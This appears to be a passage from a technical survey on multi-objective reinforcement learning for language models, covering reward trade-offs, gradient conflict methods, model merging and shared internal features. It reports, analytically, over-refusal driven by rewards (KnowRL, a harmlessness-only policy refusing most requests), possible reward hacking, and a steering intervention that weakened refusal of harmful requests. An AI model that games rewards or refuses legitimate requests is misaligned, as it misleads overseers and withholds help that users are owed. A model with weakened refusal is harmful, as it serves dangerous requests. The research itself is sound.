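A discriminator handles this especially poorly because it scores only the tokens that are present. *Rubrics to Tokens* gives an example in which an answer had to begin with "My Answer:". When it did, the discriminator gave those opening words high relevance. When the answer began with "Answer:", relevance fell sharply across the entire text. Normalising such scores may make the problem worse. If relevance varies only between 0.01 and 0.03, dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages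 unless the code guards against it, and the published formula includes no such guard.

Replaying the answer is more promising, because it compares the policy's predictions at each position and can register a word that the policy would have written. When an answer lacked required quotation marks, Zhai and colleagues found that the score moved to the opening token, where the first mark belonged. Across all the broken constraints they examined, the part of the answer with the relevant position got more than its share of the score:

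| | Share of tokens | Share of score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, constraints met | 10.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constraints broken | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, constraints met | 11.7% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, constraints broken | 1.4% | 7.4% |

Most of the score for a broken constraint still went to other tokens. These omissions were also easy to locate, since an opening quotation mark has only one correct place. A missing year of an ascent could go in several places, and a missing explanation could go almost anywhere. A replay would probably spread the penalty over every possible place, including those where it was reasonable to stop or move on.

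It is easier to assign credit for including something than blame for omitting it. If one answer in the group mentions 1786 and the others don't, that answer gets a positive completeness advantage, and a replay could direct that advantage to the date. The policy would then learn from the answer that included the date, without having to penalize particular words in the others. This works only if at least one answer includes the date, because otherwise all the answers have the same score and the reward has no effect.

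The usual approach is still to score the whole answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an elaborate version, which uses a language model to turn the facts that a good answer should contain into multiple-choice questions. The method keeps only the questions that a reader can't answer without help, then tests whether the policy's response supplies what the reader needs. Although this checks for particular facts, the result goes into one reward for the whole response.

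### Limits of the evidence, and whether anyone tested removal

Zhai and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and programs checked every reward in training. It is much easier to tell whether a query runs or an answer contains three bullet points than whether a background detail is relevant. *Rubrics to Tokens* came somewhat closer to the original categories, because it used a language model to judge constraints on matters such as style. In one factual example, the prompt required the answer to attribute recent warming to human emissions, and the discriminator picked out a sentence that attributed it to the sun.

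*CriPO* (2026) applies token-level corrections for individual criteria to medical answers. With Qwen3-4B, the tokens it located included medical facts and numbers, but also formatting, connecting words and function words. The researchers consider the function words of limited value, so the method doesn't yet isolate content cleanly.

A reward for length can't go to particular tokens in this way, and Zhai and colleagues recommend spreading it evenly. Length is one of the main links between relevance and completeness, and placing the other rewards better would not remove that link.

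None of these papers removes one category's learned behaviour from a trained model. MRTPO removes a checker's text during the replay but keeps every reward in training. A coding experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for code that runs without errors. Both versions were also rewarded for passing tests, and for staying within a length limit while passing every test. The table averages their results over four sets of problems.

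| Training | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GRPO, no error reward | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, all three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| GDPO, no error reward | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |

With GDPO, leaving out the error reward raised the share of code with errors by about seven points and changed the other two averages by less than two. This effect was more selective than that of most reward removals in question answering. The share of overlong answers changed little on average, but it fell by 3.5 points on one set of problems and rose by 4.8 on another.

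Most of the reduction in errors also remained without the reward for it. The share of code with errors still fell from 34.8% to 19.6%, presumably because code that crashes can't pass its tests. To remove the habit of writing code that runs, a developer would also have to remove the reward for passing tests.

No one has run the corresponding test for token-level placement, leaving out one reward under both GDPO and MRTPO and comparing the side effects. Even a favourable result would apply to the training signal, not the trained model. The same parameters produce every token, so a penalty on "Edward" alone still changes weights that the policy uses to write the rest of the answer.

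## Why improving one category can worsen another

Training that improves one category can worsen another for at least four possible reasons, only one of which concerns what the model can represent.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Task: no possible answer does well on both | A user wants one short sentence about Mont Blanc that also covers its height, first climbers, route and geology | Compare with the best answers anyone can write at that length |
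| Reward: the scores conflict where a reader would see no conflict | The relevance model rejects the date of the first ascent as background, but the completeness model requires it | Rescore the answers with independent judges, and compare answers of equal length |
| Optimisation: a model good at both exists, but training doesn't reach it | An update that makes the policy add the date also makes it add restaurants, and training stops before it learns the difference | Measure the angle between the rewards' gradients, and combine them differently |
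| Capacity or shared features: this model can't change one behaviour without the other | A small policy can't tell which background matters, so it copies all of it or none | Train separate or larger models as a reference |

### What the task allows

Suppose a question needs m facts and an answer makes n different claims. Then

share of needed facts covered ≤ min(1, n/m)

share of claims that are needed ≤ min(1, m/n)

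If a question requires five facts, an answer with three claims is at most 60% complete, and one with eight claims is at most 62.5% relevant. An answer with five claims can score 100% on both, so the task forces a trade-off only when the answer is the wrong length or readers disagree about what they need. At a fixed length, replacing a digression with a missing fact improves both scores.

Truth and coverage don't have to conflict. By the definitions in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an ideal answer scores 1 on both precision (the share of its facts that are correct) and recall (the share of the needed facts it includes). The two conflict when the policy is unsure of a fact. Suppose it knows four of five needed facts and is 60% sure of the fifth. Leaving the fifth out gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, while including it lowers expected precision to 0.92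 and raises expected recall to 0.92.

A system's Pareto frontier is the set of achievable score combinations in which no score can rise without another falling. A trade-off between two trained models is unavoidable only if both are on this frontier.

The human answers in QA-Feedback show roughly how relevant and complete an answer can be at the same time. Wu and colleagues judged both categories against these answers, so a human answer is relevant by definition and should be missing very little. The human answers average about 65 words. The standard policy's answers averaged 99 tokens, or perhaps 75 words, so they were long enough to be both relevant and complete.

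### Conflicts that the reward creates

A reward can create a trade-off that the task does not require. KnowRL, one of the five factuality methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the policy is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. This exceeds the +1 for declining only if p is above two-thirds, so this part of the reward favours declining whenever p is lower.

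The released KnowRL model declines most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its score still rose from 2.00 to 5.71, because the metric leaves out questions that the model declines. Scoring the same answers by the share of all questions answered correctly would show whether the higher score came with fewer correct answers.

Changing the judge can also make a trade-off appear. FLAME, another of the five methods, reported that training for factual accuracy did not reduce helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against a version trained without it. Amatya and colleagues got better factual scores than the original paper but a win rate of only 37.7%. They had to replace both the judge and the reward models used in training, so the difference could come from either.

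Independent judges are most useful when they measure something the reward does not. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims before scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers, because some of the claims that had raised their scores were true but irrelevant.

### Two parameters, two kinds of conflict

The gradient of a reward is the direction in parameter space that increases the reward fastest. Researchers usually compare two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They call a negative cosine a gradient conflict.

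Consider a model with only two parameters, x and y, and these rewards:

R₁ = −½(2x − y)²

R₂ = −2(2y − x)²

Both rewards reach their maximum of 0 at x = y = 0, so a single model is best at both. Training starts at x = y = 1, where the gradient is (−2, 1) for R₁ and (4, −8) for R₂, and the cosine between them is −0.8. A small step along their sum, (2, −7), raises R₂ but lowers R₁, because R₂'s gradient is four times as long.

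Multiplying R₂ by a quarter solves the problem. Its gradient becomes (1, −2), and the sum becomes (−1, −1), which points straight at the joint optimum. Projection also works. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, leaving (−1.2, −0.6) and (−2.4, −4.8), and a small step along their sum raises both rewards. Simple addition would also reach the optimum eventually if the steps were small enough, but R₁ would get worse before it got better.

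Now give the two rewards different optima:

R₁ = −½[(x − 1)² + y²]

R₂ = −½[(x + 1)² + y²]

At x = 0 and y = 3, the gradients are (1, −3) and (−1, −3), with a cosine of +0.8. Training improves both rewards until y reaches 0, where both equal −0.5. The gradients there are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so no way of combining the updates can improve both rewards. Projection reduces both gradients to zero, and training stops. Giving R₁ three times the weight of R₂ moves the best point to x = 0.5, which raises R₁ to −0.125 but lowers R₂ to −1.125.

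At the start of training, the cosine was −0.8 in the example without a lasting trade-off and +0.8 in the example with one. In the reweighted version of the example with a shared optimum, the cosine stays at −0.8 until training reaches that optimum, even though neither reward ever falls.

### ORPG: keeping the gradients separate

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these angles while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to be helpful and harmless. Their method computes separate advantages and a separate clipped objective for each reward, then calculates each objective's gradient over all the model's parameters. If the cosine between the gradients is negative, it projects them as in the example.

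If the cosine is positive, ORPG makes the gradients' contributions more equal. It replaces each gradient's length with its square root, adds the resulting gradients, and rescales their sum to the length of the ordinary sum. It then mixes this into the ordinary sum with a weight of 0.25 times the cosine and restores the original length. For gradients with lengths of 9 and 1 and a cosine of 0.6, this lowers the ratio of their contributions from 9 to about 7.

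The table gives scores averaged over three test sets and three training runs. GD²PO is a variant of GDPO that filters out conflicting advantages before the update.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
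| Separate gradients, balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (balancing and projection) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Almost all of the gain in helpfulness came from balancing gradients that already agreed. With simple addition, the average cosine between gradients fell from 0.69 in the first third of training to 0.52 in the last, and the researchers recorded no conflicts. The same was true with projection only, so there was nothing for projection to correct, and its tiny lead over simple addition must be chance. Opposing gradients therefore did not cause the lower scores of these versions.

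With the full method, the cosine fell from 0.66 to 0.27, and 19% of updates in the last third had conflicting gradients. The better policy had more conflict than the worse ones, which would make sense if it had come closer to the frontier, where further improving one reward lowers the other. But all these scores come from the reward models used in training, so part of the gain may be reward hacking.

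Fang and colleagues also rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems and solutions of at most 4,000 tokens. They tested each policy with a limit of 8,192 tokens and also cut the same solutions off at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | Average length, 8,192 tokens | Accuracy, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 3,165 | 43.8% |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 | 51.1% |
| GDPO | 59.4% | 1,392 | 51.9% |
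| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 | 47.0% |

ORPG did best with the longer limit but worse than GRPO and GDPO with the shorter one, so its advantage partly reflects a different balance between accuracy and length. Just adding the separate gradients gave 66.0% with the longer limit and slightly shorter solutions. Most of the gain over GRPO and GDPO therefore came from something ORPG and this simpler version share. A likely cause is that both compare lengths only among correct solutions, like the conditional length reward that improved results for Liu and colleagues.

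### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which picks the shortest weighted average of the rewards' gradients. A small step along this vector improves every reward by the same amount, unless no direction from the current policy improves them all. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length, which makes each reward's improvement proportional to its gradient's original length, so a reward with more room to improve gains more.

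The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. For reference, they also trained two policies, each on a single reward. Fast RL adjusts the reward weights during training and doesn't rescale gradients.

| Training | Helpful, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Harmless, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
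| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |

The single-reward policies show how high each score can go on its own, but not how high both can go together. The policy trained only on harmlessness got its score by refusing most requests, which a helpful policy can't do. On HH-RLHF, a second set of prompts, GAPO was also more helpful than the policy trained only on helpfulness. That test measured helpfulness and harmlessness on separate prompts, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF measures both on the same prompts. Many of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts invite a harmful answer, so part of the trade-off there probably comes from the task itself.

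Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the answers with the original model's. The comparison confirmed that GAPO had improved both qualities. But GPT-4o clearly preferred this version to one that divides each gradient by its squared length, although the reward models had scored the two almost equally.

In a separate test of four weight settings, rescaled gradients gave better results than a fixed weighted sum of rewards when the weights were fairly even, but the fixed sum was slightly better when one reward dominated. To save memory, GAPO uses only the gradients of the model's last layer, so it can't detect conflicts in other layers. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a related gradient method directly to preference data, without reward models, and reports better trade-offs in summarisation and safety.

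### Does reinforcement learning reduce interference?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that reinforcement learning causes less interference between tasks than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, code and logic, one after another.

| Training in stages | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
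|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO's advantages for one prompt add up to zero. Let S_k be the direction in parameter space that makes answer k more likely. Write it as S̄ + δ_k, where S̄ is the average over the group's G answers and δ_k is what sets answer k apart. The gradient is then

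(1/G) Σ A_k S_k = S̄ · (1/G) Σ A_k + (1/G) Σ A_k δ_k = (1/G) Σ A_k δ_k

In reinforcement learning, whatever the answers to a prompt have in common cancels, and only their differences remain. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the common part. From this, Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on the average inner product of two tasks' gradients (the product of their lengths and the cosine between them). The limit depends only on how much the answers to a prompt differ in reinforcement learning, but on the full size of S in supervised fine-tuning. They measured a length of about 7.1 for S under supervised fine-tuning and about 0.01 for δ under reinforcement learning. The cosines between tasks were around 0.1 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.001 for reinforcement learning.

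The cancellation is exact, but the limit applies to the size of the gradients, not their angle. Two very short gradients can still point in opposite directions, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale short gradients anyway. To explain the small cosines, Zhu and colleagues also have to assume that the differences between answers in one task are nearly unrelated to those in another. They found an exception when they merged their mathematics model with one trained on games such as Sudoku, and performance fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games.

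The experiments don't isolate the effect of the advantages either, because the supervised examples included long solutions written by other models and the learning rate was about three times as high. Training on the policy's own correct answers, with and without subtracting an average reward, would test this more directly.

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found substantial interference under reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 57.7 by the end of training. Yet when they trained on all four at once, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero for the model as a whole. This overall figure did not show that the gradients consistently conflicted in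 some modules and consistently agreed in others.

They also explain how a later update can do damage without any conflict in the gradients. If an update moves the parameters by d, the loss on the earlier task changes by approximately

g · d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is that task's gradient and H describes how sharply its loss curves in each direction. After thorough training on mathematics, g is close to zero, so its angle hardly matters. The curvature term can still be large. A short extra round of mathematics training brought the score back to 66.0 and raised the average over the four domains from 64.2 to 66.4. A model of the same size that was good at all four therefore existed, which makes this a clear case of an optimisation problem.

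### Why a negative angle is not evidence of shared features

Zhu and colleagues assume different tasks with independently sampled answers. Rewards for relevance and factual accuracy score the same answers, so their argument doesn't carry over. Suppose that the directions S_k for a group of answers are equally long and at right angles to one another, so that making one answer more likely has no effect on the others. The cosine between the two rewards' gradients is then

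Σ A_k^rel · A_k^fact / √( Σ (A_k^rel)² · Σ (A_k^fact)² )

This cosine is the correlation between the two rewards within the group. The four Mont Blanc answers used to explain GDPO have relevance scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 and accuracy scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the cosine is −0.58. If a group has only two answers, a short one that is more relevant and a long one that is more complete, the cosine between relevance and completeness is −1. In both cases, each reward's advantages add up to zero across the group, and the calculation doesn't use the model's internal features.

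So a negative angle may only reflect which answers the policy happened to write. Sampling a concise, complete answer could change the angle even if the model stayed the same. Comparing only answers of equal length would show how much of the conflict is due to length.

The angle between two tasks' gradients doesn't reliably predict whether training on one task will hurt the other. *ForkMerge* (2023) found no strong correlation between gradient conflict and this harm, which was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale language model training, where gradients usually agree or are close to right angles. However, *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that tasks with more conflict early in training also ended up in sharper regions of the loss, where small parameter changes have larger effects.

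### Relevance, factual accuracy and completeness

The published evidence suggests that the reward is the main cause of the trade-off between relevance and factual accuracy. In the reweighting experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of the trade-off came from scoring the share of acceptable sentences. The labelling rule for irrelevant text may also have contributed.

Factual accuracy and completeness rose together in the same experiment. Chen and colleagues note that earlier training for precision tended to make answers shorter and less detailed, but their method avoided this. In the much shorter run by Amatya and colleagues, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. The trade-off might disappear with more training, which would make it an optimisation problem, but the two runs also differed in other ways.

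The most persistent trade-off is between relevance and completeness. The human answers suggest that it isn't inherent in the task. The rewards clearly contribute to it, through the length incentive and the relevance model's mistakes about background. It is less certain how much of the trade-off would remain for human readers, because no workers marked the answers from the reweighting and removal experiments.

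Optimisation has not been tested as a cause of the trade-off between relevance and completeness. Wu and colleagues did not report the angles between the three rewards' gradients, and neither ORPG nor GAPO was tried on these rewards. During training, completeness fell and then recovered, like R₁ in the example with a shared optimum, but relevance lost nearly all of its early gain.

The evidence on capacity is ambiguous. When Wu and colleagues trained T5-large to imitate all the human answers, the relevance model accepted only 51% of the sub-sentences T5-large produced, although the human answers were relevant by definition. Either T5-large couldn't learn which background mattered, or the relevance model wrongly rejected good background. Running the relevance model on the human answers would help distinguish these explanations. If it accepted nearly all of them, the problem would lie in the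 policy, and training a larger policy on the same answers would show whether size was the limit. If it accepted only about half, much of the apparent conflict would come from the reward model.

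## Shared features inside the model, and removing one category after training

Even with a perfect relevance model, the policy may use the same internal features to stay relevant and to be complete. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations, often a direction in activation space, that affects what the model writes. If two behaviours depend on the same feature, a developer can't remove one from a trained model without changing the other.

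### Why output scores can't settle it

Two models can give the same answer to every prompt and still differ inside. Suppose one model computes a single number z from the prompt, and z sets how much background it copies, which makes the answer both more complete and less relevant. A second model computes two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which are equal for every prompt, but z₁ affects only completeness and z₂ affects only relevance. No test of their outputs can tell these models apart. However, setting z to zero in the first model changes both completeness and relevance, while setting z₁ to zero in the second changes only completeness.

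Retraining without one reward has the same limitation, because it compares the outputs of two models, and each model could produce its outputs with or without a shared feature. Finding evidence for a shared feature therefore requires examining the model's internals.

A probe is the easiest way to get such evidence. A researcher could train one to recognise irrelevant text from the model's activations, then check whether it also predicts missing information. If it does, the model may encode the two in a similar way. But the probe might only have learned to detect long answers, and the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

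A researcher could also look for components that matter to both categories, such as attention heads, which move information between token positions. Overlap suggests that the categories share features but doesn't prove it, because one head can carry several unrelated features.

The strongest evidence of a shared feature is an intervention that changes that feature alone and alters both behaviours. The result can still mislead if the intervention changes the length of the answers, because length alone affects relevance and completeness. One remedy is to compare probabilities at the same point in a fixed text. After "Balmat and Paccard climbed it first", the model could add "in 1786", which the question asked for, or a clause about restaurants. If changing one feature shifts the probability of both continuations, the text so far can't be the reason. The feature might still only make the model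 keep writing, so the researcher would also have to check whether it affects which continuation the model chooses.

### Heads that affect both hallucination and refusal

The closest direct evidence comes from *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025), which examines hallucination and the refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its results show how to look for shared features, but not whether relevance, factual accuracy and completeness have any, because refusal is not one of those three categories.

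To find heads involved in hallucination, they took questions with one right and one wrong answer and switched off one head at a time. A head's influence is

C = [log P(wrong) − log P₋(wrong)] − [log P(right) − log P₋(right)]

where P is the probability that the full model gives an answer and P₋ is the probability without the head. If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of "Whymper" by 0.9 and that of the correct names by 0.2, C is +0.7, so the head supports the false answer. A similar comparison identified heads that support refusal, and many heads appeared in both groups.

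The researchers also found an internal direction associated with false answers and pushed the model away from it. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 26.1%. But the model also gave unsafe answers to 74.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test, up from 0.8%. Both effects were much smaller at a mild setting, where accuracy rose by about one point and unsafe answers by one to three points. A comparison with a random push of equal strength would be useful, because a large enough disturbance in any direction might weaken refusal.

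In a separate test, intervening on the 20 heads with the greatest overlap also weakened refusal, so those heads matter for refusal. However, the researchers reported only the effect on harmful requests. To show that refusal and hallucination share these heads, they would also need to find that the same intervention changes how often the model hallucinates.

### Separating features within the same heads

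Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to protect refusal while they trained the model on ordinary commonsense questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. This let them pick out features specific to refusal within the overlapping heads. At each training step, they removed the part of the gradient that lay in the space spanned by those features:

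g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here g is the gradient and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal features. The rest of the update went ahead as usual. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters, with and without harmful examples mixed into the training data.

| Training | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
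| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, 10% harmful examples | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Protected, 10% harmful examples | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

With harmless data, the gap on AdvBench is about a dozen answers out of 500, so the result with harmful examples is much stronger evidence that the method protects refusal. On TruthfulQA, the protected model scored 36.5% on questions with one correct option, compared with 34.8% before training and 33.2% after ordinary training on the harmless data.

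The model could therefore improve at its new task and keep refusing, even though some heads contributed to both hallucination and refusal. Two behaviours can share a head without sharing a feature, so even if researchers found heads that affected both relevance and completeness, the two might still be separable within those heads.

### Factual error may not be one internal category

Removing a category also requires that the category exists inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned about the subject, and only weakly reflect whether its answer is true.

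A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago can correctly complete a sentence about where he taught law, but the same association can lead it to name Chicago as his birthplace. When a model has little information about a person, it may produce a plausible city without any such association.

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 short factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

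Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Some of this similarity follows from the definition of associated errors, which depends on attention to the subject. But the researchers found the same pattern when they altered the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, which the definition doesn't use.

They then tested how well several signals could separate errors from correct answers. Each figure is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

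| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The two types of error also responded differently to training. After the researchers taught the model to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

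A single factual reward penalizes both associated and unassociated errors, but the policy may have to learn to avoid them in different ways. It could avoid many unassociated errors with a general signal that it has little information about the subject, but it may have to correct associated errors one fact at a time. Disabling one "factual accuracy" feature might then bring back unassociated errors and leave associated errors almost unchanged.

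The category in QA-Feedback is even more mixed. It includes wrong names picked from a passage, which need not involve recall, and true but unsupported statements, which may look like correct recall inside the model. Cheang and colleagues did not test long answers or prompts with passages, so nobody yet knows how many internal categories the factual reward covers.

### Merging policies trained on separate rewards

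A developer can try to control categories without finding their features. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, then averaged the copies' parameters. If Δ_k is the parameter change from training on reward k, the merged model is

θ = θ_start + Σ_k λ_k · Δ_k

where the weights λ_k add up to 1. A user can change them at any time without more training. Averaging works only if the copies stay close enough in parameter space. The researchers' condition is that the merged model should do at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the copies' scores.

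In one test, they trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news, once with a reward model for completeness and once with a reward model for factual accuracy. They compared the merged models with policies trained on various weighted sums of the two rewards, using the area between each set of results and an ideal point, where lower is better. The area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training runs on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. Averaging models from two training runs therefore did about as well as a whole series of runs.

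Setting λ_k to zero removes everything that training on reward k added. However, this is different from removing category k's behaviour. For small changes, the score in category j moves by about

Σ_k λ_k · (g_j · Δ_k)

where g_j is the gradient of that score. Dropping Δ_k also drops its side effects on the other categories, and the remaining changes may still affect category k. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the factual reward led the policy to copy passages, which also made answers more complete. A merge that left out the completeness policy could keep much of that gain.

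The copies may also diverge. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging very different policies can produce one that does badly on every objective.

### Merging on the QA-Feedback rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, applied merging to T5-large and the three QA-Feedback rewards. They argue that averaging policies trained on single rewards can miss the best compromise, and give an example with two parameters:

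r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The separate rewards are highest at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The average of these points is (2, 0), where the mean reward is −3.5. The mean reward is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. Averaging the two points misses this maximum because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁.

The solution is to train each policy on a mixture of rewards that favours one of them. With 60% of one reward and 40% of the other, the average of the two resulting points is about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right. The method then calculates the merging weights for the balance the user wants.

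The researchers tested each pair of categories separately. They measured hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a set of policies matches or beats, so a higher hypervolume is better.

| Method | Factual accuracy and relevance | Completeness and relevance | Factual accuracy and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained on single rewards, then merged | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Policies trained on mixtures, then merged | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

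The merged policies mostly followed the requested balance under both methods. GPT-4 preferred the second method's answers in comparisons that varied the balance between factual accuracy and relevance, but no humans judged the answers.

The merging weights can be negative, which comes closer to subtracting a category. If one policy is trained with weights of 0.6 on factual accuracy and 0.4 on relevance, and a second with those weights swapped, a user who wants only factual accuracy gets three times the first policy's parameters minus twice the second's. This makes the effective reward weights 1 for factual accuracy and 0 for relevance. But policies formed by subtraction generally scored higher on both rewards in a pair than policies trained on one reward alone, so cancelling the weight on a reward did not remove the behaviour it had encouraged.

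Xie and colleagues also found that a policy trained mostly on factual accuracy, with some weight on the other two rewards, became more factual than one trained on factual accuracy alone. They suggest that several reward models can compensate for one another's errors. The policy trained on a single reward also drifted from its starting point faster and reached the stopping limit sooner, so less training may explain part of the gap. Either way, a reward for one category can improve a policy's performance in another, which makes it harder to tell which parameter changes belong to which category.

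*Merge and Guide*, a follow-up by the same group, adds a second stage. It merges value models as well as policies, and uses the merged value model to adjust the probability of each next token. This controls the text more directly, but it works from outside the policy and doesn't remove anything from it.

### MODPO: one trained model for each balance

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, also used the QA-Feedback rewards, with the larger LLaMA-7B. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), learns from pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. In the version with one category reward, the loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is

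−log σ( (β/w) · [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)] − ((1 − w)/w) · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] )

Here ℓ(y) is how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer, r is the category reward and w is the weight on overall preference. If the preferred answer is also more relevant, the loss pushes the policy to favour it by a larger margin. If it is less relevant, the margin shrinks and can become negative. The method keeps the categories, but the category reward is one number per answer, so the density of the original rewards is lost.

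The researchers paired each category with overall preference and trained a model at each of four weights. More weight on a category improved its score without greatly lowering the preference score. MODPO also gave better trade-offs than reinforcement learning and took 9.4 GPU hours per model, compared with 34.0 for reinforcement learning. The scores came from reward models, including those used in training.

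Zhou and colleagues also combined all three categories, using weights of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 that add up to 1. Nine of the ten possible combinations leave out at least one category. In effect, this repeats reward removal on a larger model, but the three-dimensional plots of the results make the side effects of each omission hard to read. The researchers noticed that copying passages improves both factual accuracy and completeness. They worried that this reduced three objectives to two, so they ran another test with overall preference in place of completeness.

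This is evidence that the link between factual accuracy and completeness isn't limited to T5-large. But copying scores well on both rewards, and a model could learn to copy with or without a shared internal feature. Changing the balance between rewards in MODPO also requires training another model, so MODPO can't remove a category after training.

### Telling one model which balance to use

A conditioned policy takes the reward weights as an input, so one model can serve many preferences. *One Model for All* (2026) calls a model controllable if its behaviour changes systematically with the preferences a user specifies. The simplest way to supply the weights is to put them in the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does this with prefixes such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains the policy on rewards weighted in the same proportions.

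Models may handle small differences between such numbers poorly, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results can depend on the wording. Other methods therefore feed the weights directly into the model's parameters. Panacea, for example, puts them into the singular values of a small set of added parameters, and CLP can apply them to attention layers.

In all these designs, a zero weight is an instruction to the model not to prioritise a category. The parameters that encode the learned behaviour remain, so another prompt or setting can bring the behaviour back.

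### Separate adapters

Giving each objective its own removable parameters looks more promising. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, do this with adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. Their method, LambdaMix, uses a version of GRPO and sets each layer's weights to

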